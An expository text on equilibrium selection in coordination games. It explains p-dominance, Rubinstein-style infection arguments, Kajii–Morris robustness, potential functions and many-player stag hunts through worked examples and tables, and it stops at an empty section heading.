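*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Morris, Rob and Shin, 1995) introduced a measure of how much confidence an equilibrium requires. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever they believe the others will play theirs with probability at least p. In the 4-3-0 game, the stag equilibrium is 3/4-dominant. The hare equilibrium is 1/4-dominant, because hare is at least as good as stag when the other player hunts hare with probability at least 1/4.

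An equilibrium that is 1/4-dominant is also p-dominant for every p above 1/4, so the informative number is the lowest p for which an equilibrium is p-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions and two strict equilibria, the lowest values for the two equilibria add up to 1. The risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore the one whose lowest p is below 1/2.

Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, gave each player a separate p. In the earlier game with unequal hunters, the stag equilibrium is (3/4, 1/6)-dominant and the hare equilibrium is (1/4, 5/6)-dominant. Stag's values are the two hunters' belief thresholds, so van Damme's test also applies here, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose values add up to less than 1.

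The definition also works with more than two actions, but p must then be high enough however the remaining probability is divided. *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020) gives a formula for the lowest p. For each alternative action, let L be what a player loses by switching to it when the others play the equilibrium, and let G be the most the player can gain by switching to it when the others do something else. Then p must be at least G/(G + L) for every alternative with a positive G.

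In the earlier game where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a player at the A equilibrium loses 1 by switching to C, but C pays 2 more than A if the other player chooses C. This requires a p of 2/3, while the alternative B requires only 1/3. Each of the three equilibria is therefore 2/3-dominant, and the measure ranks them equally instead of in a circle. (Global risk dominance, the stricter notion that none of them satisfied, is the same as 1/2-dominance.)

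With more than two players, p is the probability that all the others play their part.

### How a rare type of hunter drives out stag

Kajii and Morris call the next argument an infection argument. It follows Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 example in which two players coordinate by email.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the second hunter in the 4-3-0 game lives beside a rabbit warren and gets 5 for a hare whatever the first hunter does. Only the second hunter knows whether there is a warren, and sends a message if there isn't one. Every message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and every message that arrives triggers an automatic reply. The exchange ends when a message is lost, which takes 100 messages on average, including the lost one.

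| Hunter | What may have happened | Chance that the other hunts hare | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, with a warren | – | Irrelevant | Hare |
| First, no message received | There is a warren, or the first message went astray | At least 50.25% | Hare |
| Second, no warren and no reply | The first message went astray, or the reply did | At least 50.25% | Hare |
| First, one message received | The reply went astray, or the next message did | At least 50.25% | Hare |

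In the second row, the first hunter has received nothing. Either there is a warren (probability 0.01), or there is no warren but the first message was lost (probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first hunter therefore gives the warren a probability of 0.01/0.0199, or 50.25 per cent. Even if the second hunter would hunt stag when there is no warren, stag is worth only 4 × 0.4975 = 1.99 to the first hunter, while hare is worth 3.

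A second hunter who gets no reply can infer that the first message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, because the reply could be lost only if the first message arrived. The first hunter is therefore more than 50 per cent likely to have received nothing and will hunt hare. The same reasoning applies after every later message, so nobody hunts stag, even after fifty confirmations, although the payoffs are those of the 4-3-0 game 99 per cent of the time. If the chance of a warren and the chance of losing a message were both one in a million, the probability at each step would still be just over 1/2, and nobody would hunt stag.

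### Why stag can't spread the same way

Suppose the hunter beside the warren is replaced by an enthusiast who always hunts stag. A first hunter who receives no message is 50.25 per cent sure of facing this enthusiast. If every other type hunts hare, hunting stag is then worth 2.01 to the first hunter, less than the 3 from hare, so the first hunter can keep hunting hare and the infection stops at its first step. Everyone hunting stag is still an equilibrium, but so is everyone except the enthusiast hunting hare.

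Different rules for the messages wouldn't help. Think of the possible situations as links in a chain, each with r times the probability of the one before. A hunter who can't tell two neighbouring links apart gives probability 1/(1 + r) to the earlier one. To spread from 1 per cent of cases to all of them, the links must add up to 100 per cent, which requires r = 0.99 and gives the familiar 1/1.99. For stag to spread, each step must carry at least 3/4, so r can be at most 1/3. The links then add up to only 1.5 per cent. (The number 1/2 plays a similar part when an action spreads between neighbours in a network.)

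The chain also explains why risk dominance multiplies deviation losses. In the game with unequal hunters, the first hunter gives up stag when the other is more than 1/4 likely to hunt hare, so a link in which the second hunter hunts hare can be followed by one up to three times as large. The second hunter gives up stag only when the chance of hare is above 5/6, so the next link can be at most a fifth as large. Every two steps, the links shrink to at most 3/5 of their earlier size, and the chain dies out. Each multiplier, 3 or 1/5, is a hunter's deviation loss at the hare equilibrium divided by that hunter's loss at the stag equilibrium. The product of the multipliers is below 1 exactly when the stag equilibrium has the larger product of losses.

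Shin and colleagues defined the belief potential of the players' information as the highest probability that such a chain can have at every step, wherever it starts. In the message story it is 0.4975, because a chain that runs from later messages back to earlier ones has a probability slightly below 1/2. If some type of player is certain to play their part in an equilibrium, and the equilibrium's p is below the belief potential, no other equilibrium remains. In the finite cases that Shin and colleagues studied, the belief potential is always below 1/2, so this method can select hare, which needs 1/4, but never stag.

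### Following a plan or following one's interest

The hunters in the message story could do much better with a joint plan. Suppose the second hunter hunts stag whenever there is no warren, and the first hunts stag after receiving at least one message. They fail to coordinate only when the first message is lost, and their average payoffs are about 3.98 and 3.97. But a second hunter who gets no reply would rather switch to hare, so the plan isn't an equilibrium.

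In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) consider two generals who win only if both attack an unprepared enemy. If the generals follow the plan that is best for them jointly, one message is enough for a coordinated attack. If each general instead decides separately whether to attack, and the loss from a failed attack is large enough, neither ever attacks. Morris and Shin therefore expected coordination to be easier among computer processors that follow a protocol than among people with interests of their own.

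### Robust equilibria

The message story is only one way to add a small doubt, and another way might favour a different equilibrium. Kajii and Morris asked which equilibria survive every way of adding one. They considered every game with the same players and actions in which, with probability 1 − e, all players have the original payoffs and know their own. In the remaining cases the payoffs can be anything. An equilibrium is robust if, for any tolerance d above zero, every such game with a small enough e has an equilibrium in which the probability of each combination of actions is within d of its probability in the original equilibrium.

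The stag equilibrium of the 4-3-0 game isn't robust, because in the message story there is no equilibrium near it, however small e is. Showing that hare is robust is harder, since no list of examples could cover every possible doubt. Van Damme and Carlsson also reached the risk-dominant equilibrium by adding small errors to players' observations of the payoffs, but their result covers only one family of doubts.

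Kajii and Morris proved that a p-dominant equilibrium is robust if the players' values of p add up to less than 1. For hare they add up to 1/2. In a two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only robust one, unless the two are tied. In a tie, such as when a hare is worth 2, a rare type can spread either action, and neither equilibrium is robust. (Their later survey uses a slightly weaker definition, under which both are.)

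### Why hare survives every small doubt

The proof uses common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989. Something is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it to that degree, and so on. With p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

In the message story, whenever there is no warren, that fact is common 1/4-belief, because even a first hunter who has received nothing gives it a probability of 49.75 per cent. But it is never common 1/2-belief. A first hunter without a message doesn't believe it to that degree, so a second hunter without a reply thinks the first probably doesn't, and the same reasoning applies to all the later messages. Morris (1999) uses an example with this structure in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* to show that an almost certain event may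 never be common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more.

The first step of the proof shows that the whole game has an equilibrium in which everyone hunts hare whenever the 4-3-0 payoffs are common 1/4-belief. A hunter in this situation gives probability at least 1/4 to the other being in it too, and therefore to the other hunting hare. Since hare is 1/4-dominant, it is a best response. Players in any other situation can choose whatever is best for them.

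The second step shows that this situation is almost certain to arise. If the original payoffs have probability 1 − e, the probability that they are common p-belief is at least

1 − e × (1 − lowest p) / (1 − sum of the p values).

With p values of 1/4 and 1/4, the fraction is (3/4)/(1/2) = 1.5. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the payoffs are different, the probability that the players have common 1/4-belief in the original payoffs is therefore at least 98.5 per cent.

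The 1.5 per cent comes from the chain of links. A hunter with the usual payoffs who gives less than a 1/4 chance that the other hunter has them too must give more than a 3/4 chance that the other's are different. The 1 per cent of odd cases can therefore bring in at most another third of a per cent, which can bring in at most a ninth of a per cent, and so on, for a total of 1.5 per cent. Kajii and Morris used linear programming to prove that no other arrangement of the hunters' information gives a higher total.

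Oyama (2023), in *Robustness to Incomplete Information*, rearranges the bound to find how small the doubt, e, must be. Hare is the outcome at least 99.9 per cent of the time in some equilibrium if e is no more than 0.001/1.5, or about 0.067 per cent. The guarantee is weaker for the unequal hunters, whose values for stag add up to 11/12. The fraction is then 10, so a 1 per cent doubt could remove up to 10 per cent of the cases in which both hunt stag.

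The bound assumes that the players have a common prior, meaning they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned. Without a common prior, the result can fail completely. Kajii and Morris describe two players who both consider an event almost certain, but whose priors make each nearly sure that the other is one step closer to a case where the event is false. Each step then has a probability close to 1, which is enough to spread stag as well as hare. The case for hare as the only robust choice therefore depends on the common prior, which is a strong assumption for two strangers.

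### Games that the theorem doesn't settle

Some games have no robust equilibrium. In Kajii and Morris's example, three players stand in a circle and each chooses heads, tails or a safe action that pays 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if the previous player chose the opposite face, loses 1 if that player chose the same face, and gets 0 if that player chose the safe action. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to play safe, and it is strict but not robust.

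Suppose that in rare cases one player is sure to choose heads and another tails. With three players, each step of an infection can carry a probability of about 2/3, which exceeds the 5/8 needed to make a player give up the safe action. Nobody then plays safe in any equilibrium, however rare these cases are. The players also do better, with an average payoff of about 1/3 each. Small changes to the payoffs don't restore the safe equilibrium.

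The condition on the sum is also stricter than necessary. Suppose five hunters get 4 each if all of them hunt stag, and otherwise stag hunters get 0 and hare hunters get 3. Hare is still 1/4-dominant, but the five values add up to 5/4, so the theorem does not apply, even though hare is robust. In their survey, Kajii and Morris report a result for symmetric two-action games in which an action becomes more attractive as more players choose it. Except in ties, the only robust equilibrium is for everyone to choose the best response to a belief that all possible numbers of stag hunters among the others are equally likely. Under that belief, all four others hunt stag with probability 1/5, so stag has an expected payoff of 0.8 and hare 3.

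An equilibrium is also robust if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium when players may base their actions on related signals. This condition covers games such as matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time, and it isn't p-dominant for any p below 1. Robustness here concerns average behaviour. Kajii and Morris give a version with small doubts in which every type picks heads or tails for certain, and only the overall frequencies approach one half.

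### When stag survives too

The infection requires a long chain of related doubts, and without such a chain hunting stag can remain an equilibrium. For example, the players' signals might be independent, so that what one hunter learns doesn't change the probability that the other has the usual payoffs. Each hunter then remains 99 per cent sure that the other has those payoffs, and hunting stag has an expected payoff of 3.96 if hunters with those payoffs choose it. Kajii and Morris showed that every strict equilibrium survives small doubts of this kind.

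Every strict equilibrium also survives if the number of possible situations has a fixed limit. Suppose the hunters agree to stop after a set number of messages. Whoever sends the last one is 99 per cent sure that it arrives, so both can hunt stag when it does.

| Messages allowed | How often both can hunt stag in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |
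| No limit | Never |

Each extra confirmation makes coordination harder, because a hunter who expects a reply and doesn't get one has reason to doubt that his message arrived. He would learn nothing from silence if he expected no reply. Morris points out that, more generally, extra information can reduce common p-belief.

Kajii and Morris didn't think that limiting the number of situations removed the problem. A limit helps only if the doubts are small compared with the length of the chain. With doubts of 1 per cent, a limit of 1,000 messages gives the hunters almost no protection.

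Every strict equilibrium survives if the payoffs are almost certain to be common p-belief for p close to 1. For stag in the 4-3-0 game, common 3/4-belief is enough. A public announcement of the payoffs would normally achieve this, and experimenters usually make sure their subjects know the payoffs. Small doubts about the payoff table are therefore unlikely to explain many of the hare choices in laboratories, although subjects may still doubt each other's tastes or understanding.

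Rubinstein and others have argued that people with limited powers of reasoning may ignore such chains and act as if the payoffs were common knowledge. Kajii and Morris replied that limited reasoning needn't favour that assumption. They suggested that people might reasonably play an efficient or otherwise focal equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, and otherwise play an action that is part of an equilibrium whatever the details. In the 4-3-0 game, this means hunting stag, the payoff-dominant choice, after a public announcement and hare, the risk-dominant choice, without one. This rule of thumb is a suggestion about sensible behaviour and doesn't follow from the theorem.

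### Games that begin with uncertainty

Kajii and Morris added a little doubt to games in which the players know the payoffs. Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, start from games in which the players are already uncertain and ask what happens when the analyst's description of their beliefs is slightly wrong.

In Morris and Ui's opening example, a fair coin decides between two games. In the first, two players get 1 each if their actions match, and in the second they get 1 each if their actions differ. Neither player sees the coin, so every pair of actions gives them 1/2 each on average. Morris and Ui then add a rare third game, in which one action is always best for the first player, and give the players information arranged like the hunters' messages. The infection leads the players to match in the first game and differ in the second, so they get 1 each in both, although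 they have learned almost nothing about which game they are in.

No equilibrium in which the players choose independently comes close to this outcome. Morris and Ui therefore look for robust outcomes in a wider class, where players may follow related recommendations as long as each player's own recommendation reveals nothing new to them about the payoffs or the other player's information. In their main theorem, they identify robust outcomes by maximising a generalised form of a potential function, which is a single function that reflects every player's incentives.

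The theorem also covers a two-player, two-action game in which each player sees a slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs and no signal makes either action best whatever the other player does. Earlier results on such signals relied on some players having an action that was always best, like the hunter beside the warren. Morris and Ui don't need such players in the original game, because testing an equilibrium for robustness already involves nearby games that may include them. In the robust equilibrium, both players always choose the action that is risk-dominant for the actual payoffs.

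## Potential functions as a ranking of outcomes

Risk dominance compares two equilibria at a time, which is why its results can form a cycle. In the 4-3-0 game and many others, a single function over the outcomes can replace these comparisons. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied such games in 1996 and called the function a potential. Whenever one player changes action and the others don't, an exact potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. In symbols, P is an exact potential if

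u_i(a, b) − u_i(a′, b) = P(a, b) − P(a′, b)

for every player i, any two of that player's actions a and a′, and any actions b of the others.

### Building the potential cell by cell

The outcome where the first hunter hunts stag and the second hunts hare is given a potential of 0. If the first hunter switches to hare, their payoff rises from 0 to 3, so both hunting hare has a potential of 3. If the second hunter switches to stag instead, their payoff rises from 3 to 4, so both hunting stag has a potential of 1. If the first hunter then switches to hare, their payoff falls from 4 to 3, so the outcome where the first hunts hare and the second hunts stag has a potential of 0.

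| Potential | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 1 | 0 |
| **First hunts hare** | 0 | 3 |

The potential is highest when both players hunt hare, the risk-dominant outcome, although both would get more if they both hunted stag. Choosing 0 as the starting value doesn't affect this, because Monderer and Shapley proved that two exact potentials of the same game differ only by a constant. An outcome with the highest potential is always a Nash equilibrium, because any switch that benefited the player making it alone would also raise the potential.

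The earlier game with unequal hunters has no exact potential. Suppose both hunters start by hunting stag and take turns switching, first to hare and then back to stag. Their payoffs change by −1, +1, −3 and +5, which add up to 2. If the game had an exact potential, these changes would add up to 0, because the hunters end where they started. The game does have a weighted potential, a function whose changes equal each player's payoff changes once multiplied by a fixed positive weight for that player. With weights of 1/3 for the first hunter and 1/2 for the second, the potential is 1 if both hunt stag, 0 if both hunt hare, −9 if only the first hunts stag, and −2 if only the second does. Both hunting stag, the risk-dominant outcome, again has the highest potential.

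A potential function can rank the equilibria of any two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria. Each hunter's payoffs are first rescaled so that their two deviation losses add up to 1. If both are hunting hare and the first hunter switches to stag, that hunter loses their belief threshold. If the second hunter follows, they gain 1 minus their own threshold. Stag's potential therefore exceeds hare's by 1 minus the sum of the thresholds, so comparing potentials gives the same answer as van Damme's threshold test.

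### What the potential leaves out

In the 4-3-0 game, each hunter's payoff equals the potential, plus 3 if the other hunts stag. For two stag hunters this is 1 + 3 = 4, and for two hare hunters it is 3 + 0 = 3. Neither hunter can influence whether they get the extra 3, so it doesn't affect their best response and isn't part of the potential. Payoff dominance compares total payoffs, which include the extra 3, so the two rankings differ.

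*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) calls this part of the payoffs nonstrategic. It doesn't affect which outcomes are equilibria, but it affects which ones are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Changing only the nonstrategic part of any game can make its Pareto-optimal outcomes exactly the same as its pure-strategy equilibria.

In the 4-3-0 game, giving each hunter a bonus of 1 whenever the other hunts hare is enough to remove the payoff dominance of hunting stag. Both equilibria then pay 4 each, while a lone stag hunter gets 1 and the other hunter gets 3. The earlier bonus of 2 makes hunting hare together payoff-dominant. Neither bonus changes the potential, so it ranks hunting hare together first in all three versions of the game, even though that outcome pays less than hunting stag together with no bonus and the same with a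 bonus of 1.

### Why a potential rules out cycles

Let s and t be two strict equilibria of a two-player game with an exact potential P. They differ in both players' actions, because in a strict equilibrium each player's action is the only best response to the other's. Let u be the potential when only the first player has switched from s to t, and v the potential when only the second has.

At s, the players would lose P(s) − u and P(s) − v by switching alone to their actions in t. At t, they would lose P(t) − v and P(t) − u by switching back alone. Equilibrium s therefore has the larger product of deviation losses when

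(P(s) − u)(P(s) − v) > (P(t) − u)(P(t) − v).

All four differences are positive because both equilibria are strict. The two sides differ only in whether they contain P(s) or P(t), and the product rises as that number rises. The inequality therefore holds exactly when P(s) > P(t). Comparing deviation losses ranks the equilibria by their potentials, and a ranking by single numbers can't form a cycle. A weighted potential gives the same result, since it multiplies both sides by the same weights. (The proof covers only the comparison of deviation losses. Harsanyi and Selten's longer procedure can also bring in a third action.)

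It follows that the earlier game in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has neither an exact nor a weighted potential. We can also rule out an exact potential directly. When both play A, the first player loses 2 by switching to B, and the second then gains 1 by following, so the potential must be 1 lower when both play B than when both play A. By the same steps, it must be 1 lower when both play C than when both play B, and 1 lower when both play A than when both play C. The potential when both play A would then have to be 3 lower than itself, which is impossible.

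### Why the highest potential survives small doubts

The players in the 4-3-0 game are not trying to maximise the potential, so using it to choose between equilibria needs some other justification. Monderer and Shapley wrote only that "at least technically, the potential defines a refinement concept". Ui (1998) gave a justification in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, proving that an outcome is robust to a class of small doubts if it alone has the highest exact potential.

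In this class, every unusual type of player has a strictly dominant action, one that is better than any alternative no matter what the others do. The hunter beside the rabbit warren is an example. Kajii and Morris called such types "committed", though they originally allowed unusual types to have any payoffs. As before, e is the probability that at least one player is an unusual type.

Ui's short proof uses the average potential over all possible situations in the 4-3-0 game with a doubt of this kind. The unusual types take their dominant actions, and the ordinary types follow the plan that makes this average as high as possible. The plan is an equilibrium because if an ordinary type could gain by switching, the switch would raise the average, which is already as high as possible.

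If all ordinary types hunted hare, the average would be at least 3(1 − e), so the best plan must do at least as well. Let x be the probability that both hunters hunt hare under the best plan. Since no other outcome has a potential above 1, the average is at most 3x + (1 − x). Therefore

3x + (1 − x) ≥ 3(1 − e), or x ≥ 1 − 1.5e.

This is the same bound that Kajii and Morris derived from common p-belief.

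The potential can also settle games that p-dominance can't. In Ui's example, both players always receive the same payoff:

| | Second plays a | Second plays b | Second plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays a** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **First plays b** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **First plays c** | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The outcome where both players choose a is p-dominant only if each player's p is at least 3/5. These values add up to 6/5, while Kajii and Morris's theorem requires a sum below 1. The other two strict equilibria also fail this condition. The outcome where both choose a is nevertheless robust, because the payoffs are themselves an exact potential, which reaches its maximum of 4 only there. Here the potential also selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since it includes every part of the payoffs.

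Ui didn't know whether unusual types without a dominant action could change the result. In later work on games that begin with uncertainty, Morris and Ui say that a unique potential maximiser is always robust when the original game has known payoffs, and they credit this result to Ui and to Kym Pram (2019).

### Potentials for sets of actions

Ui's theorem starts from a function over outcomes, while the p-dominance theorem starts from how confident the players must be. Morris and Ui (2002), in *Generalized Potentials and Robust Sets of Equilibria*, found a condition that covers both. A generalized potential gives values to combinations of sets of actions, one set for each player. Suppose a player has a belief about which set the other's action will come from. The player's own set with the highest expected value must then contain a best response, however the other chooses within those sets.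 (If several sets tie, this applies to any that isn't contained in a larger one.)

If one combination of action sets has a higher value than all the others, the correlated equilibria inside it are robust as a group, meaning that every game with a small enough doubt of Ui's kind has an equilibrium close to one of them. An exact potential is the special case where every set contains a single action.

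For a p-dominant equilibrium, Morris and Ui start from a function that depends only on which players choose their equilibrium actions. Its value is 1 minus the sum of all the players' p values if everyone does, and otherwise the negative of the sum of the p values of those who do. When a player switches to their equilibrium action, the value rises by 1 − p if all the others are playing theirs and falls by p if they aren't. The expected change is positive when the player gives probability above p to all the others playing their equilibrium actions, and in that case p-dominance also makes the switch a best response. The function is 0 when nobody plays their equilibrium action, so the equilibrium has the highest value only if the p values add up to less than 1, as in Kajii and Morris's theorem.

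In the 4-3-0 game, the function for hare is 1/2 when both players hunt hare, −1/4 when only one does and 0 when neither does. Multiplying these values by 4 and adding 1 gives 3, 0 and 1, the exact potential found earlier.

Morris and Ui also give a game that neither earlier theorem covers. Its actions are labelled heads, tails and out here:

| | Heads | Tails | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
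| **Tails** | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When both players choose heads or tails, one of them can always gain by switching. These switches form a cycle, and a potential would have to rise at every step of it, so no potential exists. The only strict equilibrium is for both to choose out, but each player would need to be 3/4 sure that the other will choose out, and these two probabilities add up to 3/2.

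Now each player has two sets of actions, "heads or tails" and "any action". The generalized potential is 2 if both players have the first set, 1 if both have the second and 0 otherwise. If a player assigns probability L to the other being limited to heads or tails, the first set has an expected potential of 2L and the second 1 − L, so the first is better when L is above 1/3. In that case the better of heads and tails gives more than 5/6 and out gives less than 2/3, so the first set contains a best response. The second set always contains one because it includes every action.

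The potential function is highest, at 2, when each player's set of actions is heads and tails. The only equilibrium within those sets is for each player to choose heads half the time, which pays each of them 2.5 on average. This equilibrium is therefore robust. Because one of the sets available to each player contains every action, the equilibrium is robust whatever payoffs the unusual types have.

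Another of their examples is closer to a stag hunt. The table shows the row player's payoff in a symmetric game, with the value of Morris and Ui's function in brackets.

| | Other plays 0 | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 0** | 5 (5) | 3 (4) | −4 (1) |
| **Play 1** | 3 (4) | 7 (6) | 4 (5) |
| **Play 2** | 0 (1) | 6 (5) | 6 (7) |

A player's payoff changes by twice as much as the function when they move from 0 to 1, and by the same amount as the function when they move from 1 to 2. A weighted potential would need the same multiple for both moves. Morris and Ui showed that the multiples can differ if higher actions by one player make higher actions more attractive to the other, and each player has diminishing returns from raising their own action. Both conditions hold here, and the function is highest when both play 2, so that outcome is robust, even though it pays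 each player 6 and both playing 1 would pay each 7.

### Games with two complementary actions

An outcome that maximises a monotone potential is robust. Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, showed the converse for two-action games in which each player gains more from an action as more of the others choose it. In these games, except those with special ties in the payoffs, every robust outcome maximises a monotone potential.

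A monotone potential has to meet a weaker condition than an exact one. To show that hunting hare together is robust, we need a function that is highest at that outcome. Whenever a player switches from hare to stag, the function must also change by at least as much as that player's payoff does, after rescaling.

*Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Oyama, 2023) gives the other half of the proof. Suppose the players leave an outcome one at a time in a random order, and each expects those earlier in the order to have switched and those later to have stayed. If some way of drawing the order gives every player an expected gain from switching, it can be used to build an infection in which nobody plays the original outcome, however small the doubt. If no way of drawing the order gives every player an expected gain of at least zero, a monotone potential exists.

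In the 4-3-0 game, the first hunter to leave the stag equilibrium loses 1 and the second gains 3. If a coin decides the order, each expects to gain 1, so stag isn't robust. The first hunter to leave the hare equilibrium loses 3 and the second gains 1. To avoid an expected loss, each hunter would have to go second at least three-quarters of the time. They can't both do that, so hare is robust.

In *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games Revisited*, Oyama and Takahashi (2024) extended the result to games with ties, for outcomes where everyone chooses the same action. They also gave an example in which players choose different actions and the outcome is robust but does not maximise a monotone potential.

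### Games without a useful potential

Every game has a trivial generalized potential that puts all the outcomes in one set, but we can conclude from it only that the players will end up near some correlated equilibrium. In some games, such as this example from Morris and Ui, no potential singles out one outcome. Three players each choose A or B. If all choose A, the first player gets 6 and the others get 1 each. If all choose B, everyone gets 2. Otherwise nobody gets anything.

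Oyama and Takahashi's random orders show why neither unanimous outcome is robust. When the players leave A, the first to switch loses their payoff from A and the last gains 2. Suppose player 1 usually switches second, and so loses nothing, while players 2 and 3 are equally likely to switch first or last. Players 2 and 3 then each expect to gain about 1/2, and player 1 also expects to gain if they sometimes switch last.

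When the players leave B, the first to switch loses 2 and the last gains their payoff from A. The following order gives all three an expected gain:

| | Goes first | Goes last | Expected gain from leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 70% | 25% | 0.10 |
| Player 2 | 15% | 37.5% | 0.075 |
| Player 3 | 15% | 37.5% | 0.075 |

Small changes to the payoffs don't help, because all these gains can be strictly positive. Without a potential that singles out an outcome, we lose the single-number ranking and the guarantee that its top outcome survives every small doubt. To predict what the three players will do, we would need to know what they doubt and what each has learned.

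A potential can still narrow the possibilities even when it doesn't select a single equilibrium. Morris and Ui describe a game like the earlier one with three players in a circle, but with a third action that is rewarded only if everyone chooses it. The set of correlated equilibria in which everyone chooses heads or tails is robust, although no single equilibrium is.

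## Stag hunts with many players

A hunter with one partner can decide what to hunt using only the payoffs and the probability that the partner will hunt stag. With three partners, the hunter also needs to know how their choices are correlated. If each partner is 50 per cent likely to hunt stag, the chance that all three do is 1/2 if they always act alike, but only 1/8 if they choose independently. Several selection criteria select the same equilibrium in every symmetric two-player stag hunt but can select different ones in larger games, because they rest on different assumptions about this correlation.

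Van Damme and Carlsson defined a stag hunt for n identical players who choose at the same time. A player who hunts hare gets x, a number between 0 and 1, whatever the others do. A player who hunts stag gets p(k/n), where k is the number of stag hunters, including that player. The function p never falls as k rises, and it reaches 1 when everyone hunts stag. Hunting stag, the risky action, could also represent taking goods to a market, where the chance of finding a trading partner depends on how many other people go.

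If a lone stag hunter gets less than the hare payoff x, the game has two strict equilibria, everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare. A mixed group can't be in equilibrium unless its stag hunters get exactly x. If they get more, the hare hunters would gain by joining them, and if they get less, the stag hunters would gain by switching to hare.

### Four hunters, four answers

Suppose four hunters get 10 each if all of them hunt stag. If anyone hunts hare instead, the stag hunters get 0. A hare hunter always gets 3, so x, the hare payoff divided by 10, is 0.3. Stag is the better choice if the chance that all three others hunt stag is above 0.3.

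| Belief about the other three hunters | Chance that all three hunt stag | Expected payoff of stag | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| They all act alike, and stag and hare are equally likely | 1/2 | 5 | Stag |
| Each independently hunts stag with probability 0.7 | 0.343 | 3.43 | Stag |
| Every number of stag hunters from 0 to 3 is equally likely | 1/4 | 2.5 | Hare |
| Each independently hunts stag with probability 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.25 | Hare |

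Assuming that the other hunters all act alike gives the same answer as comparing the products of the players' deviation losses. Each hunter loses 7 by leaving the stag equilibrium alone and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium alone, so the products for four hunters are 7⁴ = 2,401 and 3⁴ = 81. Because (1 − x)ⁿ is larger than xⁿ whenever x is below 1/2, the cutoff is 1/2 for any number of players, even though any one of them can ruin the hunt. Werner Güth defended this rule in 1990 by supposing that each player thinks everyone else already knows the solution and will therefore make the same choice. Van Damme and Carlsson found it somewhat counterintuitive that the number of players makes no difference.

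The probability of 0.7 comes from Harsanyi and Selten's longer procedure. As with two players, a hunter chooses stag when z, the probability the hunter initially assigns to the others all hunting stag, is above x. This happens with probability 1 − x. Harsanyi and Selten also assume that different hunters' values of z are independent, so the chance that three others all hunt stag is (1 − x)³. The cutoff is the solution of x = (1 − x)³, about 0.318. The tracing procedure changes nothing here, because identical hunters all have the same best response to this starting belief. The assumptions are in some tension, since each hunter treats the others as a block while the theorist treats them as independent.

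The equal-weights belief gives every number of stag hunters the same probability. Only one of the four possible numbers leads to a successful hunt, so the expected payoff from hunting stag is 10/4 and the cutoff is 1/4. When hunting stag also has a payoff in smaller groups, the cutoff is the average of p(1/n), p(2/n), ..., p(1).

The independent 50-50 belief gives a cutoff of (1/2)³ = 1/8. Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen arrived at this cutoff by asking how much doubt each equilibrium can withstand. A hare hunter in this game sticks to hare until each of the others is 66.9 per cent likely to hunt stag, because 0.669³ is about 0.3, whereas a stag hunter sticks to stag only until each of the others is 33.1 per cent likely to hunt hare. Hare withstands more doubt, so their rule selects it.

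Three of the four beliefs give each other hunter a 50 per cent chance of hunting stag and differ only in how correlated the hunters' choices are. If you learn that one of the others has chosen stag, the chance that a second has too is 1 when they act alike, 2/3 under the equal-weights belief, and 1/2 when they choose independently. Under equal weights, learning that two have chosen stag raises the chance for the third to 3/4, so the chance that all three choose stag is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or the 1/4 in the table.

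### How the cutoffs change as the group grows

Each criterion selects hare when x is above a cutoff. If all n hunters are needed to catch the stag, the cutoffs are 1/2, the solution of x = (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, 1/n and (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Number of hunters | Deviation-loss products | Harsanyi and Selten | Equal weights | Independent 50-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
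| 4 | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.2 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |

With x fixed at 0.3, only the independent 50-50 belief selects hare when there are three hunters. When there are five, only the comparison of deviation-loss products still selects stag.

The cutoffs fall towards zero because the hunt fails if even one player is absent. If the payoff from hunting stag is instead the share of the group that hunts it, all four cutoffs approach 0.5 in large groups. If the payoff is the square of that share, they approach 0.5, 0.382, 0.333 and 0.25, in the order of the table, so the criteria still disagree.

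Independence is an especially strong assumption in a large group. Suppose the hunt succeeds if at least 60 per cent of 10,000 hunters take part. If each hunter decides by tossing a fair coin, the share who hunt stag will be very close to half, and the hunt is almost certain to fail. Someone who knows nothing about the others but assumes they choose this way will therefore be nearly sure what the group will do. The equal-weights belief leaves the group's behaviour uncertain and gives success a probability of about 0.4.

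### Where the equal-weights belief comes from

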